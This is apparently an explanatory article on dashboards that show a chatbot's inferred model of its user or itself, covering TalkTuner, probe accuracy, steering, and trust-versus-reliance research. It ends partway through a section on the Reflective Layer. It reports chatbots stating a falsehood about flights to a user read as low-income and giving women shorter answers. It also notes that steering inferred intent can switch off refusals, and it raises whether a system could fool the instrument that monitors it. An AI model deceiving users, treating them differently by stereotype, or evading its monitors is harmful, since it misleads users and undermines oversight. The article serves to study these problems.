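# AI dashboards that show the system model or the user model: effects on understanding, trust and reliance

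## What an AI dashboard shows and how its effects are measured

An AI dashboard is a display that appears beside an AI system's normal output and reports on the system's internal state. Some dashboards also have controls that let people change that state. A dashboard may show information about the user, such as a chatbot's estimate of their age or schooling, or about the system, such as its confidence in an answer, its next planned step or its tendency to flatter. Designers hope that people who see more of a system will use it better, and researchers have tested whether they do with chatbots, school software, loan decisions and control stations for unmanned vehicles.

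The case for putting a dashboard beside a chatbot comes from the essay *The System Model and the User Model*, in which Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) of Harvard University argued that AI systems need instruments just as cars need fuel gauges and ovens need thermometers. They based this argument on the world model hypothesis, a conjecture that the important aspects of a neural network's behaviour can be tied to an interpretable model, inside the network, of some part of its world. A Tesla's touchscreen already displays such a model, a simplified picture of the road ahead, but Tesla's engineers designed that model explicitly. Viégas and Wattenberg conjecture that networks contain such models even when no engineer put them there.

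### Activations, user models and system models

A language model cuts a text into short pieces and turns each piece into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies and adds these numbers using weights fixed in training, and the last layer gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They depend on what the user has typed, while the weights are the same in every conversation, so a dashboard has to read the activations to report on the current user. It usually does this with a linear probe, a simple classifier. To build a probe for age, for example, researchers collect texts by writers whose age group they know, record the activations for each text, and fit one coefficient per activation so that the weighted sum is high for one group and low for the other. The coefficients define a direction in the space of possible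 activations, and a gauge can show how far along that direction the current conversation's activations lie.

A probe that predicts well shows only that the information is present in the network's activations, and the network may not use it to produce replies. To test this, researchers shift the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the replies change. This matters for a dashboard because its display is faithful only if it shows what drives the output.

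Viégas and Wattenberg's main reason for believing the hypothesis is that people who look for interpretable representations often find them. Researchers have found single neurons in image networks that respond to curves, lamps or floppy ears, and a neuron in a language network that tracks sentiment. They have also found a representation of the board in a language model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. These are mostly narrow or artificial tasks, and successful searches are more likely to be published than failed ones, so this is much better evidence that some such models exist than that they account for what a large chatbot does. Viégas and Wattenberg concede most of this, and call the opposite view, that a language model is a haphazard collection of statistics, "certainly plausible". They fall back on a weaker claim that is enough for their purpose, which is that a network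 may mix interpretable models with inscrutable memorised statistics, and displaying the interpretable part could still be useful.

Viégas and Wattenberg think two parts of the world model are relevant to nearly every user. One is the *user model*, the network's model of the person interacting with it. They give an example from Portuguese, where a speaker often has to choose a grammatical gender for the listener. In one dialogue, ChatGPT used masculine forms, even when the user asked for help choosing clothes for a formal event, and switched to feminine forms once she mentioned a dress. If the world model hypothesis holds, a gender feature inside the network changed value at that moment. Viégas and Wattenberg point out that the behaviour alone does not establish this, since any program that continues text using the statistics of its training data would make the same switch. The same issue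 exists in English but is harder to see. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if she is getting fashion advice for a teenager in Cleveland, and a wrong guess about age or country would be more serious in medicine or law. A user model may also include judgments about the user. For example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told one person, "You have not been a good user."

The *system model* is the network's model of itself. It might include a feature that indicates whether the network is producing fiction or non-fiction, since its training data contain both, and others related to deception or helpfulness. Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately define the term loosely to include any feature that bears on the system's overall behaviour, and they avoid "self-model" because it suggests consciousness. The term can also be extended to displays of confidence, plans and written reasoning, but it then covers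 readings with very different origins. A trait gauge may come from activations and a confidence score from a separate calculation, while the displays for operators of unmanned vehicles, which come in three levels of detail, need no probe. All of these give the user information about the system, but there is no reason to expect them to be equally faithful.

### The display beside the conversation

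Viégas and Wattenberg argue that a dashboard could be useful even though a chatbot can already talk, because there may be information about its internals that the system cannot or will not express in words. Some of the most important information, such as a negative attitude towards the user, may also be simple enough to show with a light. They compare this to the way people read one another's smiles and drumming fingers while listening to what they say. A dashboard would also give the user information that the system itself may lack, which would be a safeguard if a system ever tried to harm people.

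They recommend an old-fashioned design of gauges, dials and blinking lights, which they call "steampunk". These may work better than anything new because they can show abstract quantities that match no human expression, and because a panel that looks like machinery reminds users that they are talking to a machine. For the same reason, they advise against cartoon faces. A drawn creature representing the system's "emotions" would imply far more than the data warrant, and a drawn portrait of the user would be worse because it would invite many unintended inferences. They also recommend emphasizing sudden changes, and their mock-up uses an orange highlight to mark a reading that has just jumped from factual towards fictional. A reading that the system is judging the user negatively should stand out like a car's low-fuel light.

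They also want the display to show imperfect readings. At a stop light, the neighbouring cars on a Tesla's screen sometimes flicker and jump between lanes. This is jarring, but the driver learns from it that the car's picture of its surroundings has faults. A chatbot's display might likewise show the system's estimate of its user switching between adult and child, and she could then clarify which she is. The analogy works well for the user model, because a user can check a reading of her age against her actual age, just as a driver can look through the windscreen and see that the car in the next lane has not moved. It works badly for the system model, because the user has nothing to check a reading of "non-fiction" or "helpful" against. Flicker would still warn her of a problem, but she would get no warning if the reading were steady and wrong.

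Viégas and Wattenberg worry that useful information can still be unwelcome. Automated inference of gender brings many problems even where gender is relevant to the task, and a programmer who sees the system's accurate estimate of her skill may feel insulted. They suggest asking whether a user-model feature is true, necessary and kind, three tests borrowed from a saying about speech. They also worry that a malicious user might watch the gauges to steer a chatbot into a bad state faster. They think the benefits outweigh this risk, as a speedometer is worth having although it tempts some drivers to see how fast the car will go. They barely discuss a harder question, whether a system could learn to fool the instrument that reads it or get the user to describe the readings to it. They suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions, which addresses only the second possibility.

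Viégas and Wattenberg argued for all of this without running any experiments or user studies. They stated that they had not found specific evidence of a system model or a user model in any large system. They expected that only extensive experimentation would determine which features help.

Two years later, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) restated the case for engineers in *Dashboards for AI*, an article in the National Academy of Engineering's magazine *The Bridge*. *Dashboards for AI* adds a section on technical feasibility, which discusses sparse autoencoders, a technique that may find many interpretable groups of neurons automatically, and "causal" features, which researchers can use to control a model's output in predictable ways. It also cites TalkTuner, a 2024 system from their own laboratory and the first working user-model dashboard. Because steering is now possible, the article shifts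 the emphasis from monitoring to control. Viégas and Wattenberg compare the dashboard to the artificial horizon and the altimeter, which made aircraft safer and easier to control, and suggest that steerable dashboards may matter most for vulnerable users such as children. They also argue that, just as speed limits depend on speedometers, a society that never sees the internal readings of AI systems will find it hard to agree on limits for them. The article omits the earlier sections on plain gauges, imperfect readings and cartoon faces. Both versions leave "wide open" the question of which internal states help users, and when.

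### Mental models, trust and reliance

A user model is the AI system's model of the person using it, while a *mental model* is the person's own idea of how the system works. For example, someone may believe that a chatbot gives everybody the same answer (her mental model) while the chatbot's activations represent her as a teenager (its user model). The two can affect each other, which is partly why people build dashboards. In *AI Dashboard Design*, a 2024 talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Viégas described a real-time display of a chatbot's user model and said that an initial study suggested it could change people's "own mental models of AI". A changed mental model isn't necessarily a better one, and it may not lead to better decisions.

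According to the line printed above the 2025 article, dashboards can promote "transparency and user trust", but more trust is an improvement only where the system is trustworthy. *Trust* is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. *Reliance* is behaviour, which researchers measure by observing whether a person follows the system's output. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on the evaluation of explainable AI, notes that attitudes do affect reliance but that people may claim to trust a system and then act as if they did not. It also warns against inferring trust from reliance. A person short of time, for example, may follow a system she distrusts.

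People can rely more on a source they trust less. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. They rated the experts higher on knowledge and the AI systems higher on what the paper calls social affordances, and these social affordances determined where they went for help. Because this evidence comes from interviews, it doesn't show how common the pattern is among people in general.

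Even a good trust questionnaire does not measure whether people follow a system's advice when they should. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, describes a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both change when experimenters make a system more or less trustworthy, and the short form predicts people's intention to rely on the system, but not whether they go on to do so at the right moments. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares conversational with graphical decision support for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance" and states that it did not record whether people accepted particular recommendations.

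Counting how often people follow the system's advice is also an inadequate measure, because the advice is sometimes wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out the standard definitions. *Overreliance* is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. *Appropriate reliance* is following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, which requires being able to tell them apart.

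An invented example shows how far agreement with an AI system and decision quality can diverge. Suppose the system advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 80 of them. People make the decisions using one of two displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases): people follow | 76 | 74 |
| AI right: people reject (underreliance) | 4 | 6 |
| AI wrong (20 cases): people follow (overreliance) | 14 | 8 |
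| AI wrong: people reject | 6 | 12 |
| Agreement with the AI | 90 | 82 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 86 |

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so correct decisions include both the right answers people followed and the wrong answers they rejected. That gives 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions with display A and 74 + 12 = 86 with display B. People agree with the AI more often when they use display A, but they make fewer correct decisions. With display B, they reject good advice two more times (underreliance) and accept bad advice six fewer times (overreliance). Display B is therefore better as long as a case of underreliance does less than three times the harm of a case of overreliance.

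*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the general relation between agreement and accuracy. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right and *a* the share in which people follow it. If people cannot tell good advice from bad, their expected accuracy is (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*a*. In the example, that is 74 per cent at display A's level of agreement and about 69 per cent at display B's. Users of A were 8 points more accurate than this, and users of B about 17. The level of agreement also limits how accurate people can be. Anyone who follows 90 of 100 recommendations when only 80 are right must follow at least ten wrong ones, so accuracy could have reached at most 90 per cent with display A, compared with 98 per cent with display B.

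The formula implies that when the AI is right more often than not, expected accuracy rises with agreement, even for people who cannot tell good advice from bad. A display can therefore improve decisions just by making people follow the AI more often, and an experimenter who reports only accuracy may wrongly conclude that the display helped people judge the advice. Experimenters need to report reliance alongside accuracy, with separate figures for right and wrong advice.

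Real data show a smaller divergence between agreement and accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues that compared static with interactive explanations of an AI's advice. With interactive explanations, agreement rose from 85.9 to 87.9 per cent, while accuracy fell from 61.5 to 60.7 per cent. These differences are too small to show that interactivity does harm. The AI alone would have been about 67 per cent accurate, so people did worse than the AI with either type of explanation. Agreement is also a poor guide to the quality of clinicians' decisions. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) examined over 15,000 decisions by 330 practitioners in four diagnostic settings. Agreement between humans and AI reached 81 per cent, but the AI's influence on decision quality varied significantly. They call agreement rates and switching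 rates insufficient as measures.

The table above does not show whether people who accepted wrong advice would have made the same mistake alone. Suppose that, without advice, people would have erred in 8 of the 20 cases in which the AI is wrong, and that with display B they follow the AI in exactly those 8. By the definition above, they overrely in 40 per cent of the cases with wrong advice. But the advice has misled nobody, because they kept to their own judgment in all 12 cases where they would have been right alone. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures that take a person's initial answer into account. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was initially right resists wrong advice, and *relative AI reliance* is the share in which a person who was initially wrong adopts right advice.

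Both measures require an experiment in which people decide first, see the AI's advice and then decide again. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used this procedure. It isolates the effect of the advice, but Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions include no independent first judgment and that people may stick to their first guess. The objection applies especially to dashboards, which are designed to be on the screen while the person is still deciding.

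### What studies have measured

Raees and Papangelis state that research on human-AI decisions has primarily used trust measures, and that the "vast majority" of earlier studies explored trust. They do not count how many studies measured trust where they meant reliance, but their search gives an indirect indication. Of 729 results from two databases, only 22 empirical studies that assessed appropriate reliance with objective measures remained after screening. The other 707 cannot all be counted as mistakes, since the screening also removed surveys, theoretical papers and studies without human subjects or decisions. But it did remove several studies because they recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) had already judged in *A Survey of AI Reliance* that research into how humans rely on AI was lagging behind the spread of the systems.

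Even these 22 studies differ in what they measured. Nine added a trust questionnaire to their behavioural measures, and eight reported agreement. Thirteen measured overreliance, and the eight that measured underreliance were all among them. Leaving out underreliance, as the other five did, is a serious omission, because a display that scared people into rejecting all advice would score perfectly on overreliance. Definitions also vary, sometimes within one paper, so two studies can report the same rate of overreliance and have measured different things. Raees and Papangelis count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance in their text, but the formula in their appendix counts only initially correct decisions that people changed to incorrect ones because of the advice, divided by the number of initial disagreements.

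In their review, Raees and Papangelis list explanations by example, explanations by feature and displays of the AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though each of these findings is based on only one to three studies. Interventions that made people think before accepting advice did better. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

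Nearly all of this work also concerns tasks with a fixed right answer, which people can accept or reject. Conversations with a chatbot seldom have one. For example, fashion advice that suits a teenager may be wrong for the 53-year-old who asked for it, so a count of right and wrong recommendations would need to specify who the user was.

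## TalkTuner: showing people the chatbot's estimate of who they are

In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues at Harvard, advised by Viégas and Wattenberg, built the kind of dashboard their advisers had proposed a year earlier and tested it with users. Their system, TalkTuner, puts a panel beside an ordinary chat window. The panel shows the chatbot's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status and updates it after every turn. The user can overrule the estimate. The chatbot is LLaMa2Chat-13B, a model with 13 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. The team needed a model with public weights because a probe has to read activations, and companies that sell access to a chatbot seldom let outsiders see them.

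### Training the probes on invented users

Training the probes required conversations labelled with the user's attributes, but real chat logs rarely include details such as age or education. The team therefore had ChatGPT and LLaMa2Chat play users with assigned attributes, which served as the labels. Age had four categories (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), education had three (some schooling, high school, and college or more), and socioeconomic status had three (lower, middle and upper). Gender originally included a non-binary category. According to *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the project's web page, the team removed it after finding many problems in the generated conversations and in the resulting classifiers, which confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. As a result, the panel can only place a user somewhere between male and female.

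To read an attribute, the team appended the beginning of a sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last word. They took these from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. Call this list *x*, and let *w* be the list of coefficients fitted for one category, for example "older adult". The probe computes

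p = σ(w·x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here w·x is the weighted sum of the activations, and σ, the logistic function, converts that sum to a number between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 50 per cent, 2.75 gives 94 per cent and −2.75 gives 6 per cent. The percentages on the panel come from these probes and measure the probe's confidence in its classification, not the chatbot's confidence about its user, although someone looking at the panel would naturally confuse the two.

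On synthetic conversations, the reading probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

### Whether the probe reads the user or the words

A probe's high accuracy does not show that the chatbot has a user model. Someone who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce" is probably rich, but a probe might get this right just by detecting the words "Rolls-Royce". In their talk *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, Viégas and Wattenberg (2024) described a test of this. They ordered car brands by average price, from Kia to Rolls-Royce, and put each brand into two sentences, "I have a … car" and "George told me his friend has a … car". Only the first gives evidence about the user's own wealth. They also tried a version about the user's father, whose car does give evidence about the family's wealth. They took the result as evidence for a model of the user rather than a model of the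 words.

The test is well designed, but it covers one attribute and very short messages. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), a re-analysis by an independent researcher, offers a much less favourable comparison for the published accuracy figures. Garg trained a classifier to predict the label from the text alone, without looking inside the chatbot. It used n-grams (short runs of characters or words) from the same synthetic conversations and scored between 92 and 98 per cent. The accuracy of every published reading probe fell within the 95 per cent interval around the corresponding text score.

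Garg calls the text score a floor, and the distance between the floor and the best possible score the headroom. The useful number is the share of the headroom that a probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 0.96 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.97 recovers a quarter of the headroom. But the headroom is only four percentage points, so a one-point error in the floor would erase the result. The headroom is small because the role-played users were written to reveal their attributes, so the text alone is nearly enough to identify them. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on those from LLaMa2Chat, its accuracy dropped to between 76 and 90 per cent, so some of the cues it relied on were specific to how GPT-3.5 played the users. He concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule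 out a user model.

That seems right, and the car test is still useful evidence, since a classifier that had only learned to associate expensive brands with wealth would give much the same reading for George's friend's Rolls-Royce as for the user's own. The team's follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered several open-weight chatbots and applied probes trained on synthetic conversations to Reddit comments by real people who had stated their gender. Without further training, the probes were right 89.5 per cent of the time. This figure is more informative than the original 94 to 98 per cent because the comments were not written to display the writer's gender. It still needs to be compared with a text floor, because people of different genders may well comment on different subjects.

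### Changing the estimate

Stronger evidence comes from intervention. The team left the conversation as it was and added a multiple of a probe's coefficients to the activations while the chatbot was producing its answer:

x′ = x + N·w

*N* sets the strength. The probe's sum becomes w·x + N(w·w), and because w·w is always positive, the probe's reading must rise. That rise follows from the arithmetic alone, so it isn't evidence about the chatbot. The test is whether the text of the reply changes in the expected direction.

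Changing the user model did change the chatbot's answers. *Demo of our TalkTuner system* reports that as the team pushed the activations harder towards "upper class", LLaMa2Chat recommended more and more expensive New York apartments and cars. This graded response is stronger evidence than a single changed answer, because merely damaging the network's computation would be unlikely to raise prices step by step. In the 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues repeated the intervention on 120 requests and found that it had the same effects on the output as stating the user's attributes in the prompt. They found that the user model causally affected the output in every chatbot they tested.

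The probes that read the user model most accurately did not steer best, so the team trained a second set, the control probes, for steering. The two sets point in visibly different directions in activation space, which complicates the claim that the panel is faithful. The panel's percentages come from the reading probes, while the best evidence that the user model drives the replies comes from the control probes. If the two directions overlap, as they probably do, a high reading for "upper class" will usually go with answers suited to an upper-class user. But the steering results do not guarantee that the percentage on the screen tracks what shapes a particular reply.

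In Viégas and Wattenberg's version of the most troubling example, a user living in Boston asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. When the user's socioeconomic status was set to "middle", the chatbot replied that plenty of airlines "offer direct or connecting flights". When it was set to "low", the chatbot answered the same question with "Unfortunately, there are no direct flights from Boston to Hawaii" and suggested changing planes in a city such as Los Angeles or Seattle.

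The change of status altered a statement of fact, and the two statements cannot both be true. To adapt reasonably to a tight budget, the chatbot might have mentioned the direct flight and added that a connection is often cheaper. A user who sees only the second answer has no reason to suspect a problem. One pair of replies does not show how often this happens, and a chatbot can also contradict itself between two runs by chance. Still, this example shows why the user model matters more clearly than the outfits and apartments do, since people can judge for themselves whether a suggested jacket suits them but usually ask about flights because they do not know the answer.

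### The panel and its 19 participants

The finished panel shows categories and percentages for each attribute, and a button beside a category lets the user pin it. Pinning adds the control vector to the model's activations from then on. The user can also regenerate the last reply and compare it with the old one. For example, if someone pins "male" after asking for clothing advice, the new answer contains more masculine clothes.

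The team tested the panel with 19 participants, most of them highly educated. The study used three tasks and three interfaces: the plain chatbot, one with a panel that only displays the estimate, and one with a panel that also has controls.

After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average, and they had become more accurate as the conversations went on. The figure leaves out socioeconomic status, the attribute behind the Hawaii example. It is also hard to judge without a baseline. If, hypothetically, all 19 participants were adults, 17 had been to college and 10 were of the same gender, a panel that showed everyone "adult", "college or more" and the more common gender would be right in 46 of 57 cases, or 81 per cent. With a group that uniform, 78 per cent would not be impressive. The improvement over the turns is better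 evidence that the estimates drew on the conversation, since a fixed guess would not improve.

Over all turns, the estimates were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a possible reason, at least for the gender estimate. It describes the same kind of probe trained on another model. That probe classified a neutral message as male with 94 per cent confidence, a sum of +2.75 in the formula above. "Dad of three" raised the sum to +5.5, or 99.6 per cent. "Mum of three" lowered it by the same amount, to zero, or 50 per cent. The probe would therefore classify a man correctly even if he gave no clue, but a woman would have to reveal more than that she is a mother to be classified as female.

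It is hard to tell whether this lean comes from the chatbot or the probe, because the panel would look the same either way. A lean in the chatbot would fit ChatGPT's use of masculine forms for Viégas until she mentioned a dress. But the probe could also produce it, since its training conversations were full of clues about gender and it has to assign a gender even to a message with none. The difference matters a lot to the user, because in the first case the chatbot is treating her as a man, while in the second the probe is only misreporting the chatbot's estimate.

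### How the participants reacted

*Demo of our TalkTuner system* reports that 11 of the 19 participants found the panel enjoyable and wanted to use it in future, nine called it engaging or interesting, and seven said, without being prompted by a rating scale, that it made the chatbot more transparent. Eight were surprised that a user model existed and by how accurate it was. The panel changed their mental model of the chatbot, since they had not known that it might be estimating who they were.

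Five participants felt some discomfort. One described "an uncomfortable element" in the idea that AI was analysing who they were behind the screen. Others thought of people unlike themselves, such as someone with little money who might not enjoy having to set a control to "low". Participants also worried about privacy, but some concluded that if the user model is there anyway, it is better to see it and be able to adjust it. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025), a feature published by a Harvard research centre, gives a related example from the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain. An AI system that sells cars could chat with a buyer and estimate fairly accurately how much the buyer is ready to spend. A panel would show the buyer this estimate but would not stop the dealer from using it, and a buyer who corrected it might only make it more valuable to the dealer.

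The panel could raise or lower participants' trust in the chatbot. They trusted it more when its user model described them accurately, but the panel also helped them find stereotyped behaviour, which often reduced their trust. Some discovered that the chatbot gave shorter and less detailed answers when it classified the user as a woman. Viégas and Wattenberg noted that people loved testing the system and found examples of bias themselves, and wondered whether such panels could let the public audit chatbots.

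The fall in trust looks justified, because someone who sees that pinning "female" shortens the answer has learned something relevant to how far to rely on the chatbot. The rise is harder to defend, since a correct guess about a user's age is no reason to believe what the chatbot tells her about flights. In the Hawaii example, a low-income user whose panel correctly reads "low" would, on this pattern, trust the chatbot more, even though it would wrongly tell her that there are no direct flights.

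### A reading can be true of the person or true of the chatbot

One man in the study asked what to wear and got suggestions for dresses. If his panel had shown "female", it would have been wrong about him but might have accurately described the chatbot's estimate of him, since that estimate would explain the dresses. A panel showing "male" would have been right about him but useless to him, because it would have hidden the reason for the answer.

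A dashboard reading can be accurate about the person or about the model. Researchers can check the first by asking the person, and the second by testing whether the chatbot contains the estimate and whether it affects the replies. The 78 per cent figure measures accuracy about the person. A dashboard is meant to show what is in the model, so only accuracy about the model makes it faithful. The two kinds of accuracy coincide when the chatbot has judged its user correctly, but the user then has the least need for a dashboard.

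The participants seem to have judged the panel in the first sense, and they probably had no alternative, since a user knows her own age but cannot check the activations herself. The earlier comparison with a driver who checks the car's screen against the road therefore holds only in part. When the panel shows the wrong age, the user can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the chatbot's estimate is wrong or the probe has misread it. Using the controls to set the correct age helps with this. If the answer changes, the chatbot was probably working from something else before, and if it stays the same, the reading may not have mattered.

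A probe can detect a user attribute that has no effect on the chatbot's replies. *It's How You Ask*, a 2026 paper on gender bias, tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with messages that varied in writing style and in the name the user signed. A probe could read the gender of the name from the model's activations with up to 71.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but the name had no effect on the replies. The writing style did affect them, and probes could read it much more easily. A panel built on the name probe would often have shown the correct gender for the signature, but it would not have helped the user understand why she got her answer.

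A third possibility is that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. Weaver reports that participants suspected this at a 2025 workshop where Viégas and Wattenberg showed their prototype. If the synthetic users in the training data talk like caricatures of older or rich people, a probe will learn the caricature. It may then output "older adult" for a 30-year-old who mentions a transistor radio, whether or not the chatbot has inferred this. Participants proposed using real conversations instead.

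### What the study's design leaves open

The team concluded that users appreciated seeing the internal state and that the panel increased their sense of control. The interviews support this for the 19 people involved, but they don't show how much of it came from seeing the estimate. Participants filled in questionnaires only after using the plain chatbot and after using the version with controls, so no ratings cover the display alone. Any difference between the two sets of ratings could come from the panel, the controls, or the pleasure of making a chatbot rewrite its answer for a different person. This matters to designers because a display is easy and safe to add, while controls that alter the model's activations change how the chatbot behaves. The controls may account for much of the difference, since comparing two answers to the same question is the obvious way to discover a stereotype.

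The study also did not measure appropriate reliance. It did not count how often participants accepted bad suggestions or rejected good ones, and questions of taste would have made that difficult. The Hawaii example suggests a way to do it. An experimenter could collect factual questions that the chatbot answers correctly for one kind of user and wrongly for another, mix them with questions it answers correctly for everybody, and randomly assign people to a plain chatbot, a display or a display with controls. If the panel helps, people who have it should reject more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones, whereas they would reject more of both if it only makes them "wiser and more distrustful", in the words of the 2024 talk.

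The group's small size and its make-up also limit the findings. Highly educated people who agree to try a research prototype are likely to be more curious than most users and more willing to experiment with the buttons. The group included very few of the people whom a wrong estimate could hurt most, such as those with little schooling who receive less detailed answers.

### Reading and steering user models in newer systems

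Later research has mostly improved the methods for reading a model's inferences about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts*, a 2025 paper on stereotypes, trained probes of the same type on newer open models, using the same unfinished sentence about the user, but gave each probe an additional class, "no information". A dashboard could use this small change directly, leaving the display blank when the user has given no clue, whereas a probe with only two classes might show 94 per cent male. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced such inferences to individual neurons. In its test messages, invented users said, for example, that they liked going to the gym and lifting heavy weights. The model then had to fill in the "gender" field of a Wikipedia-style biography, which made a normally hidden inference appear in the text.

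Results are much weaker on real conversations than on role-play. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used two collections of chats with known user demographics, PRISM and Community Alignment. Probes on the open models Gemma and Llama did better than chance and better than always naming the largest group, but only in some of the later layers. On PRISM, the Gemma probe for education did not do so in any layer. The researchers also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to infer the demographics from the conversation. The table gives its F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of its guesses for a group that were right with the share of the group's members it found.

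| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always naming the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |

The model beat the fixed guess only for gender and English proficiency, and it did far worse than the guess for education. People's ordinary questions may often contain too little information to infer much about them. If so, a panel that shows a confident percentage is misleading, even if the chatbot is acting on that estimate.

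The most thorough attempt to measure the second kind of accuracy is by Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They note that a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth, since the aim is to find out who the model takes the user to be. They therefore gave a model a conversation followed by multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option, averaged over several orderings of the options. They then ran two frozen copies of the same model. The first copy processes the conversation, and a trained matrix **A** compresses its activations into a list of 128 numbers, *v* = **A***h*. The second copy receives only the question, so all its information about the user has to come from these 128 numbers. A second trained matrix, **B**, converts them into a vector that is added to the second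 copy's activations, giving *h* + **B***v*. Training adjusts **A** and **B** until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the model that was given the conversation.

Holmov and colleagues did this for 13 attributes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, with about 58,000 real chats and adversarial prompts. With Llama, probes trained on messages with explicit cues, where the user in effect announces the attribute, scored 0.99 on such messages but 0.43 on natural conversations, where the target was the model's own belief. The other two models showed nearly the same drop. Probes trained on the model's beliefs reached about 0.7 on natural conversations. TalkTuner's probes might not drop as far, because its synthetic dialogues are longer and less blunt than a one-line cue, but they were also trained on users written to reveal their attributes.

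Steering also improved. With Llama, pushing the 128 numbers towards a target changed the model's answer about the user in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for pushing the raw activations and 13 per cent for a random push of the same size. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because it was trained on this kind of question. The new method also changed answers about the other twelve attributes in 37 per cent of cases on average. If a dashboard used this control, a user who corrected her age might unknowingly change what the chatbot assumes about her education, and the panel would have to show her that.

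The 13 attributes include the user's intent, which raises a problem that TalkTuner's four demographic attributes did not. Holmov and colleagues found that changing the inferred intent changed how readily the model refused the same harmful request. Displaying the inferred intent could help an honest user whose question has been refused, but a control for it would let a dishonest user turn the refusal off. Viégas and Wattenberg had worried that a malicious user might watch the gauges. The controls seem more dangerous, and a designer could reasonably let people see this attribute without letting them edit it.

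The four experiments that Holmov and colleagues set out are all on models, and none shows a panel to a person. The 2025 follow-up by Chen and colleagues leaves the effect on users' trust to future work. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) presents the *Latent Mirror* as a radical extension of TalkTuner that would let people inspect and edit a user model built up over months or years of conversations, but nobody has built it. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) tested an activation display on 246 people, but the display showed the chatbot's own traits.

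*Steerable Chatbots* (2025) is the closest thing to a successor that was tested with users. It compared a prompting baseline with chatbot interfaces built on activation steering. In one steered interface, the user sets a preference with a slider, and in another, the system infers the preference and displays it. The preferences covered things like cost, cuisine and ambiance, so the interfaces dealt mostly with what people want rather than who they are. Participants stated their true preferences in advance, which gave them a standard for judging the inferred ones without requiring them to disclose personal facts such as a low income.

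## The Reflective Layer: showing ChatGPT users what can be inferred about them

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Reflective Layer, a research probe that shows people what a language model infers about them from their ChatGPT histories. A team led from Carnegie Mellon University built it to find out how people react to such inferences, and 18 people used it on their own conversations. The Reflective Layer works from the text of conversations, whereas TalkTuner reads a chatbot's activations, which outsiders cannot do with ChatGPT.

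### Memories and inferences

A *memory* is a piece of a user's input that a chatbot stores, word for word or in paraphrase, and reuses later. An *inference* is a conclusion about the user that she never stated. Monteiro and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write an email requesting sick leave from her manager. The chatbot could store a memory that she asked for sick leave. She hasn't mentioned her position at work, her relationship with her manager or her health, but a language model can make plausible inferences about all three because it has learned from its training data how workplaces operate and how people write to their bosses.

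In a fuller version of the example, the user asks for help with a sick-leave note, says she can send a client handoff that night, and mentions that she woke up with a fever again. A chatbot could store each of these observations as a memory. The Reflective Layer infers from them that she may feel pressure to work while sick, and rates this inference at 78 per cent for confidence and 84 per cent for sensitivity. Users can check a memory by recalling whether they said it, but an inference is harder to check because it can be wrong even when every message behind it is true.

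The Reflective Layer adapts General User Models, an earlier system that turns records of a person's computer use into statements about her for AI assistants to use. Monteiro and colleagues show the statements to the person herself. She uploads her exported ChatGPT history, and the software selects up to 100 recent conversations and up to four of her messages from the beginning and end of each. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, extracts observations about her and links each one to its source message. The software then searches her other conversations for related observations, giving more weight to recent ones. GPT-5.1 Chat, a stronger model, draws inferences from the combined set and sorts them into six categories: identity, psychometric traits, interests, behavioural patterns, relationships and goals. It also merges duplicates and adjusts its confidence in an inference when other evidence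 supports or contradicts it.
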